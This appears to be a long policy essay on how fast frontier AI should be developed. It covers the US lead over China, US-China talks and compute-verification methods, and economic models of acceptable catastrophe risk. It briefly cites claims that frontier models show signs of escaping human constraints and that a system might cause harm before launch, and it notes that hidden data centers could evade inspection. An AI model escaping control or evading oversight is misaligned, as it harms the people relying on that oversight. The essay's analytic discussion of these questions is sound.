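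The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead. American labs want protection from copying, so they have a reason to estimate high. If the figure is right, distillation accounts for most of the roughly ten months by which China is closer than its compute alone would predict.

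If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese labs would have fewer new models to distill, fewer new methods to read about and less new technology to steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American labs stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the current American lead.

### How much delay could the lead pay for?

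Suppose American labs are *L* months ahead, and a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on American progress and slows down with it. If American labs go at a fraction *p* of their usual speed, Chinese labs go at (1 − *d*) + *dp* of theirs. Every month, the Chinese labs then gain (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) months on the American ones, while the American labs fall 1 − *p* months behind their own original schedule. Dividing the lead by the first rate and multiplying by the second gives the total delay when China draws level:

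delay = *L*/(1 − *d*)

The total delay does not depend on the speed *p*. With an eight-month lead and one-third dependence, American labs could stop for 12 months or work at half speed for 24. Either way, they would have delayed AI by a year by the time China caught up.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Delay with a 4-month lead | Delay with an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
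| None | 4 months | 8 months |
| One third | 6 months | 12 months |
| Two thirds | 12 months | 24 months |
| All | No limit | No limit |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year implies a dependence of one third if the lead is eight months and two thirds if it is four months.

Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay AI by three and a half to five months. An eight-month American lead would survive that delay even if Chinese labs needed no American help. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would be harder to absorb. A two-year delay would use up the eight-month lead even if Chinese labs relied on American help for two-thirds of their progress.

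It is unrealistic to assume that Chinese labs depend entirely on American work. The Chinese lab Zhipu reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June with its GLM-5.2, which shows that Chinese labs can do more than follow. Even if they depend partly on American work, a slowdown in the United States might take a while to affect them. American models already on sale would remain available for distillation, and a rule requiring labs to spend most of their compute on customers would keep those models widely available. If Chinese labs begin to automate their own research, they will depend on American work less each month.

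A cautious American government would plan for less delay than the table allows, so as to keep part of its lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take over, but labs that had lost investors or moved staff to other work would need time to do that.

### Is China racing?

The second premise is that China wants to get to very powerful AI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies promoted this idea for their own benefit. American worries about an AI race began in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales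 pitch.

Other companies also used this story to their advantage. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking military contracts, which they won. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan, using the rivalry to argue for policies ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

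People use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says it calls for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world. Each company's conclusion suits its business, which is a good reason to check its claims about China against other evidence but doesn't make them false. A Transformer article reports that some of the people who pushed for chip controls under President Biden came from research groups that worried about catastrophic risks and had no chips or models to sell. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder helped pay for some of those groups.

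China's actions are the better evidence against a race. Its main national AI strategy, AI+, aims to get AI into factories, offices and services, and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, which a crash program would probably require. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI.

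But a government can neglect AGI while its companies pursue it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. The gap in test scores also shrank without a national crash program, so the lack of one does little to reassure people who fear a Chinese lead.

### What China says about the danger

Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI risk in much the same way as American lab executives. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk he had seen in such an authoritative outlet. On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and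 set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

In some respects, China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Since 2023, companies have had to put many chatbots through a security assessment before offering them to the public. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. But these rules mostly concern what reaches the public, and none limits how fast a lab can train its next model.

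Nobody has shown whether China would slow down if the United States did, because the United States has never tried. Officials in Beijing can also argue that slowing down would hand the lead to the United States. The first line of the 2025 American AI plan described a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

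### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

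Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

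Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes somewhat further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to work together on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

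None of these agreements limits the pace of AI development. China isn't solely to blame for that, since in Shenzhen Trump was the one who objected to common rules. Xi's position is easier for him to take because he hasn't said which kind of limit he would accept. A limit that froze the American lead would hurt China, but one that let Chinese labs catch up first would help it.

### What a verified agreement would have to observe

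Each government would first need to know where the other's chips are. A country could declare most of its data centers and train models in a hidden one. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to use satellites, infrared sensors and chip suppliers' records to look for large stocks of chips, as they already track nuclear material. Both countries also use data centers in other countries, so an agreement covering only their own territory would miss some of their compute.

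Even a small hidden data center could matter eventually. The compute needed to train a given model may be falling tenfold a year, according to IFP. At that rate, somebody with a hundredth of the chips used to train today's best model could train an equally good one two years from now. If the requirement halves only every eight months, they would have to wait nearly four and a half years.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Training draws power in large surges because thousands of chips work in step, whereas serving customers uses power more evenly. A meter outside the building could detect the difference. A country might disguise one pattern as the other, so inspectors would need other methods too. They could rerun a random sample of the recorded work and check that the results match. Chips could also report securely on the code they run.

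Some rules are much easier to check than others. Inspectors could plausibly confirm that a data center is used only to serve customers, but IFP doubts that anyone could confirm that a lab trains models only in ways that make them safer.

Most of these methods are not yet working prototypes, and they would have to withstand attempts by a national intelligence service to defeat them. Without them, the AI Futures Project says, the two countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips to trust an early agreement. But an agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year if the United States slowed down alone. It would also create a new danger, because if the countries kept adding chips that they weren't allowed to use for research and the deal then broke down, both could race much faster than before.

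Export controls make verification easier by leaving China with fewer chips to hide, but they also make it harder by pushing China to produce its own chips, which American officials can't count from sales records.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse than going fast?

The fourth premise is partly a value judgment. Amodei has warned that China could surpass democratic countries economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The investor Marc Andreessen considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. Anyone who expects AI to give one government lasting control over the others has good reason to fear that that government will be a dictatorship.

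That fear has to be weighed against the danger from the technology itself. Suppose a slowdown would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 30. Slowing down is then the better choice unless a Chinese lead would be more than a third as bad as the catastrophe. People who think catastrophe means human extinction will consider a Chinese lead only a very small fraction as bad, while those who think a catastrophe is a remote possibility will doubt that a slowdown could lower its chance by 10 points.

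The harm from a Chinese lead would also depend on how fast AI was improving at the time. Several companies have held the lead in AI since 2022, and none has gained lasting control from it. A lead of a few months could be decisive if an AI system were rapidly improving itself, but that is also when rushing is most dangerous. American labs can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so China might steal a system that they had rushed to build first.

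## How fast would be best, and for whom?

Even if the United States could slow down without losing its lead to China, people would have to wait longer for whatever good AI can do. The best pace depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the danger of moving faster, and companies have reason to underestimate both.

### Benefits and harms that labs ignore

Inventors keep very little of the value their inventions create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies had collected about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got most of the rest. A company that expects to keep so little of the value it creates will do less research than its customers would like.

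Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 what research is worth to everybody. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year, and that growth stops for that year too. Output is then lower by one year's growth, *g*, in every later year. At a discount rate of *r*, the present value of that loss is *g*/*r* of a year's output. Dividing it by the share of output that goes to research gives the return on each dollar. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and a research share of 2.7 percent, a dollar of research returns about $13. They then allow for the years between research and its use, and for the other investment that growth requires, but find it hard to get the return below $4.

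This is a strong argument that ordinary innovation is too slow, but a weaker argument that frontier AI is. The $4 figure is an average for all research, so it is a poor guide to the return on the next billion dollars spent by a lab that is already racing its rivals. Unlike most inventions, frontier AI could also cause a deadly catastrophe, and people outside the lab would bear nearly all of the harm, which is a reason to want slower development. Several economists have tried to estimate how much danger the benefits would justify.

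### How much is more wealth worth?

The best-known attempt to answer this question is Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10 percent richer and carries a 1 percent chance of killing them all. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. The 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain from AI, so people should use it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then offsets the whole gain.

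How soon people stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and people stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent risk. If the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1, they never start, whether γ is 1 or 2, because the risk is as bad for them as losing 12 percent of their consumption a year, which is more than AI would add.

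Jones also considers a one-time risk, taken when people first adopt AI. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent and γ is 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Infinite wealth on the first day would raise that only to 7.1 percent, because a γ above 1 puts a ceiling on the well-being money can provide. But if AI also halves the death rate, extending the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value in the model the way extra dollars do.

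*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes a similar comparison and reaches a much more cautious answer. Its planner wants the best for humanity, discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects AI to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with γ at 1 and about 0.001 percent with γ at 2.

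The 0.28 percent limit depends on a questionable starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the least a person can survive on, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People would then already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that money could ever bring, so any wealth AI created would add almost nothing. A year of life would also be worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. If it is instead worth six times a year's consumption, as Jones estimates, the same formula gives a limit of about 16 percent.

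Their main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, holds up better. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the share falls only to about 80 percent.

### Damage that people can't undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start from the assumption that a new technology might prove disastrous. In their example, the chance of this is 20 percent, and if the technology is disastrous, people find out after 20 years on average. By then, half of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back. The damage in each of them is between one and five times its output.

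Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. A planner should therefore let the industries with the least potential for damage adopt the technology first and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, but almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

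It can be best to go slower with a better technology. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if it keeps improving quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to technologies that could do a lot of damage.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. But the model describes only how the technology spreads. It improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and people learn as much by waiting as by using it. If the main danger arises inside a lab before any hospital or bank buys the product, slow adoption gives little protection.

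### Getting through the danger quickly

All of these models treat life without AI as safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it isn't if dangerous technology already exists. A world with nuclear weapons faces some risk every year, and faster progress might shorten the time until people have better protection. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

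The paper's argument depends on the kind of risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it distinguishes state risk, which people face for as long as they are in a dangerous situation, from transition risk, which comes from trying new things. Doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk. But if doing them twice as fast makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises the total.

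A made-up example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Let *A* be the total hazard from existing dangers and *B* the total hazard from new experiments, both at today's pace. At *s* times today's pace, people get through the dangerous period in 1/*s* of the time, so the first hazard becomes *A*/*s*. If the yearly hazard from experiments grows with the square of the pace, their total becomes *Bs*. The sum *A*/*s* + *Bs* is lowest when *s* = √(*A*/*B*). The safest pace is therefore twice today's if *A* is four times *B*, and half today's if *A* is a quarter of *B*.

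Most people who want to slow AI down think the experiments are by far the greater danger. The theory doesn't contradict them, because it covers technology in general, and AI could be the exception. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) say that acceleration stops being safer if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds enough risk. Someone in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, as a reason to expect this with AI. The argument is that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. If so, a richer world with more researchers and chips would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI.

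### Surgery for a fatal illness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, also argues for building it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure most of what kills them.

His simplest case compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, people would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds. About 0.07 percent of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, and at that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected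 years when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

Bostrom also considers letting people wait while researchers make AI safer. He concludes that they should wait until another year of research would save less life than would be lost to deaths during that year, so he wouldn't necessarily launch at a 97 percent risk. The table applies his formula to an initial risk of 50 percent.

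| How much the risk falls each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The falls are relative, so a 10 percent fall lowers a risk of 50 percent to 45 percent. When research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth it, and when it is very fast, people soon have most of the safety they can get.

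These waits are probably too short. The model uses an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, or about 200 million people a year, which is more than three times the actual number. Using the actual rate would make the best wait in the third row about 20 years, but that is too long because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The right answer lies between the two.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

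Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone has AGI from a pause between building it and launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. After a few weeks or months of very rapid progress and perhaps another year of fast progress, they would run out of easy improvements. In many of his scenarios people should hurry to build AGI, and in most they should pause for a few months or years before launching it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

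Gan's model supports an early pause. But if Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most from the finished system, a pause now would use up patience and money that would do more good later.

Bostrom's plan, however, requires labs to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing, and competing labs may be unwilling to. He also places nearly all of AI's danger at launch, but a powerful system might do serious harm before anyone decides to launch it, as the July attack on Hugging Face suggests. He says that his analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from secret projects to a ban that never ends.

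### From 97 percent to 0.28 percent

Bostrom's limit is almost 350 times as high as Growiec and Prettner's, but little of the difference comes from their expectations about AI's capabilities. The next table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time in each model.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: people live 1,400 more years, no discounting | 97% |
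| Same, with 3% discounting | 44% |
| People live 60 more years, 3% discounting | 15% |
| Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth, γ of 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Same, with Jones's value of a year of life | 16% |

The 15 and 16 percent figures are similar only by coincidence, and neither is an estimate of how much risk people should take. But a few ordinary changes close most of the gap.

The most important difference between the models is whether AI extends life. Growiec and Prettner's planner gains only money from AI, and extra money soon adds little value. People in Bostrom's model gain more than a thousand years of life, and the value of each extra year hardly falls. When Bostrom counts later years for less, that change alone lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 percent. Anyone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life should therefore put much more weight on the cautious models.

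At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this year, which removes most of the value of living to 1,400. A lower discount rate can justify taking either more or less risk, depending on whether AI extends life. In Jones's model with infinite wealth and γ at 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't extend life, because the future lost to extinction counts for more, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

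Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Suppose that avoiding extinction also preserves future lives worth *F* years for each person now living, and that those lives would happen even without superintelligence. Launching is then worthwhile only if *x* is below 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). If *F* is 100,000 years, or about 1,400 future people for each person alive now, the limit is 1.3 percent. Lowering it to 0.28 percent would take about 6,600 future people for each living person, which is a lot, but humanity could last long enough to produce them.

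Finally, the 97 percent and 0.28 percent figures both assume a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If waiting makes AI safer, people should often refuse a risk that they would accept if the only alternative were never having AI. In the 10 percent row of the first table, they would accept a 97 percent risk rather than never launch, but if waiting is possible, they wait until the risk falls to 19 percent. Jones says he leaves out the option of waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing is best in some cases.

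### Who should want it sooner?

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Poor people also have more to gain from AI and, in Jones's model, more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch. That would be fairer if the poor could count on getting the treatments, as his calculations assume.

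In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, finds the argument reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, and says that the concern of the old for their grandchildren roughly cancels that of the young for their parents. But people can also want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead, and no opposing concern cancels that wish. Häggström thinks most people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000.

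A lab that launched superintelligence would be like a surgeon operating on everyone at once, and Häggström also thinks it should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a serious objection to a small group choosing the date. It is less clear what it implies about waiting, because the people who would die in the meantime haven't consented to a delay either.

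In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* in the formula to stand for the share of people a launch would kill, instead of the chance that it would kill everyone. The formula would then justify killing 97 out of every 100 people so that the other three could live 1,400 years each, since that averages 42 years across all 100. Hardly anyone would agree to that, which suggests that total years of life are a poor guide when a decision takes years from some people and gives them to others.

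### Does direction matter more than speed?

Bostrom agrees that if medicine could slow aging without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. An AI that only helps to find drugs might therefore provide much of the benefit with little of the danger. This argument is one version of the broader view that people should worry less about how fast AI improves than about which kinds they build.

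Its best-known defender is Daron Acemoglu. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has often helped its owners at other people's expense. The Namibian's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* illustrates the concern with Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded gasoline and the refrigerant Freon. Both worked very well, but leaded gasoline poisoned people and Freon damaged the ozone layer. Delaying either by ten years would have helped less than finding a better substitute.

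Acemoglu worries most about what he calls "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without making companies much more productive. At a self-checkout, for example, customers do the cashier's job, but the store saves too little to hire anyone else. He would like more AI that helps nurses, teachers and electricians do things they can't do now.

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an economist replies that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds apart in advance. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, and lasers now carry much of the world's data. Automatic telephone switches cost many American women their jobs as operators, and some never found work as good. But later groups of young women found other jobs, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. The economist recommends helping displaced workers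 instead of stopping the machines, and warns that big AI companies would end up writing the rules.

The reply is persuasive about job-by-job steering, because an official would have to predict how a new product will change tasks, productivity and hiring, and what other inventions it will lead to. But governments can affect direction without such forecasts. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Companies therefore have a reason to automate even where a worker would cost less before tax. Congress could reduce that bias by taxing the two more equally.

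Governments can also pay for research that companies neglect, as the United States did in the Second World War. Safety research is a good candidate because labs have too little reason to do it. But changing the direction of research doesn't replace a decision about speed. If a lab moves half its chips from capability research to safety research, it changes direction and slows down at the same time.

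### What the models can say about the market pace

Most of these models have a planner making a single choice instead of a market. They calculate how much risk the benefits would justify, not how much risk the labs are taking. Growiec and Prettner say their framework isn't suitable for finding the best growth rate. Judging the market pace would also require knowing how dangerous it is. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a risk of 5 to 10 percent, AI researchers' median estimate, is too high if AI brings only wealth, but easily acceptable if it also halves the death rate.

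Acemoglu and Lensman compare the pace companies choose with the pace a social planner would choose, and find that companies move too fast. But they assume that a company captures all the value its technology produces. This leaves out Nordhaus's reason for expecting the market to be too slow, which is that companies capture only part of that value.

A lab ignores most of the good it does as well as most of the harm, but the two don't cancel out when the danger could kill everyone. Suppose people have well-being worth *W* today, and AI would add *B* but kills everyone with probability *x*. They should go ahead only if *x* is below *B*/(*W* + *B*). A lab that collects a small share of *B* and has nothing else to lose expects to gain whenever *x* is below 1. The size of its share affects how much it will spend on AI, but not how much danger it will accept.

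AI labs and their executives have something to lose, so they won't accept unlimited risk, but they have much less at stake than everyone else combined. A market could therefore invest too little in AI's most useful applications while taking too much risk at the frontier. Subsidizing all AI would fix the first problem but worsen the second, and slowing all of it would do the reverse. Governments would do better to pay for research whose benefits companies can't collect, such as cures for neglected diseases, and to limit the most dangerous work separately.

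## Can a forecaster say what the market will do without taking a side?

Before people can decide whether to change the pace of AI development, they need to know what it will be if nobody intervenes. Forecasters who try to tell them often add that they are only describing the future and don't recommend it.

The distinction between a prediction and a value judgment goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality described how things are and then, without explanation, started saying how they ought to be.

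In a 1917 lecture published as *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber argued that a scientist can tell people how to reach a goal and what else will happen if they pursue it, but not which goal to have. He knew that scholars' values decide which questions they study, but he wanted their answers to be ones that even a person with opposite values would have to accept.

### Hanson's baseline

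Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took this approach unusually far in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software. He calls each copy an "em", short for emulation, and applies standard economics to a world full of them. Because companies can copy a good worker as often as they like, wages fall until most ems can barely afford the computers they run on. Humans mostly retire and live on their investments.

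Many readers find the future Hanson describes horrifying, but he largely declines to say whether it would be good. "I'm not trying to recommend this world," he told Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He said he assumed light regulation and plenty of competition because supply and demand is the case economists know how to work out, and he compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost.

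Hanson's better reason for starting with a baseline is that people can't tell what an intervention would achieve unless they know what would happen without it. A town considering a sea wall should first find out how high the water will rise. He adds that hardly anyone does this work because it is taboo to describe in detail a future in which society has failed to prevent something people dread.

His colleague Bryan Caplan, in a critique for Econlib (2016), replied that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson describes ems as our descendants and says very little about the lives of biological humans. Caplan argues that an author who really had no opinion on whether ems are people would have split the book evenly between ems and humans. Caplan also objects to Hanson's wording, though both are describing the same imaginary facts. Hanson writes that robots will dominate the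 world and sideline ordinary humans, but in his scenario those humans are fabulously rich, and Caplan thinks the plain description is that they have a great life.

Caplan's most useful objection is to Hanson's baseline, an economy that doubles every month. He argues that something as ordinary as zoning could prevent this. Hanson could reply that ems will take off wherever the rules are loosest, but even those places have plenty of rules. A world with almost no regulation therefore wouldn't come about by default, because governments would first have to repeal many laws.

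Fitch asked whether humans could protect themselves by making every em agree, before it was created, to leave Earth after a year and a half. Hanson said, "Yeah, that's just not going to work." He may be right, but his book isn't evidence that people would fail if they tried to coordinate, because he assumed at the start that they would coordinate very little.

### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

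Most forecasts about AI are conditional on something else happening or not happening. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced that everyone on the AI Futures Project's forecasting team now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

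A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to add the chance of a slowdown. If that chance is *s*, and the chance of the new AI arriving in 2027 is *p* without a slowdown and *q* with one, the overall chance is

(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*

Suppose *p* is 70 percent and *q* is 20 percent. Someone who gives a slowdown a 10 percent chance should be 65 percent confident that the AI will arrive in 2027, and someone who gives it an 80 percent chance should be only 30 percent confident. Both can still agree completely with the forecasters about what labs would do if left alone.

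The condition also affects how anyone can check the forecast. If Congress stopped the labs in March and no such AI appeared by December, the forecasters would be neither right nor wrong. But if lenders panicked and the labs ran out of money, the forecasters would be wrong, because nobody would have chosen that slowdown. Much also depends on how long a delay must be to count as "substantial".

People tend to drop conditions like this when they repeat a forecast. Even the post's own subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition. Yet the post calls it incredibly urgent to pause or pace AI development, which would make little sense if the date were settled.

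A headline had already misrepresented one of the group's forecasts. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone by mid-2030. When the group later moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, the Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, treated this as a new date for the end of the world, although the article itself noted that the forecast gave no such date.

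### What counts as doing nothing

Climate researchers have argued for years about a similar baseline. Around 2010 they adopted four standard scenarios for greenhouse gases, and the highest, RCP8.5, described a world with heavy coal use and no climate policy. Many papers and news stories called it "business as usual". In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called that label misleading. The scenario assumed coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to almost 5°C of warming, whereas policies already in force were expected to lead to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of it, and that it remained the best match up to the middle of the century.

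The two sides disagreed partly about coal and partly about what "usual" means. It could mean no climate policy, the policies already in force, or those that governments have promised. The choice changes how much any new law appears to achieve. A law that holds warming to 2.5°C prevents 2.5 degrees of warming if the baseline is 5°C, but only half a degree if it is 3°C.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but it allows for a deliberate speedup. It can therefore include tax breaks for chips and faster permits for data centers, so it isn't strictly a forecast of what the free market would do. It is probably still a more useful baseline for a member of Congress than a pure market forecast, because a new law would be added to the policies that already exist. Given those policies, a limit on labs wouldn't be the first time the government has interfered.

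### Which future to publish

A forecaster with a range of possible dates has to choose one for the title. The *AI 2027* team chose its most likely single year, although its members' median forecasts were somewhat later. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining this.

A scenario set in the most likely year and a table of probabilities can both be honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in each of the next two years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. Most readers remember 2027 anyway, because a scenario is more vivid than a table of percentages.

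The AI 2027 team describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and says its goal was accuracy. Two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. The first figure was an average over categories of predictions, whereas averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent from the start. They thought the second method was worse but published its result too, so readers can disagree with their choice.

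Sometimes an employer affects what a forecaster says publicly. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast held up well enough for OpenAI to hire him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that while he worked there, he was limited in what he could say publicly about the future, and the sequel he had promised never appeared. People who read only the published forecasts of those years couldn't have known what was missing.

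Hanson's remedy is to write more scenarios. He told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people could define many scenarios, apply standard theory to each, and use betting markets to estimate which technologies will arrive and when. This would help a good deal, though somebody would still have to choose which scenarios to work out in detail, as Hanson did when he spent a whole book on one.

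### Forecasts that change the future

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied simultaneous invention, gave the best-known account of how a prediction can make itself true, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a 1948 essay he described a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when drivers hear that a traffic jam is expected and take another road.

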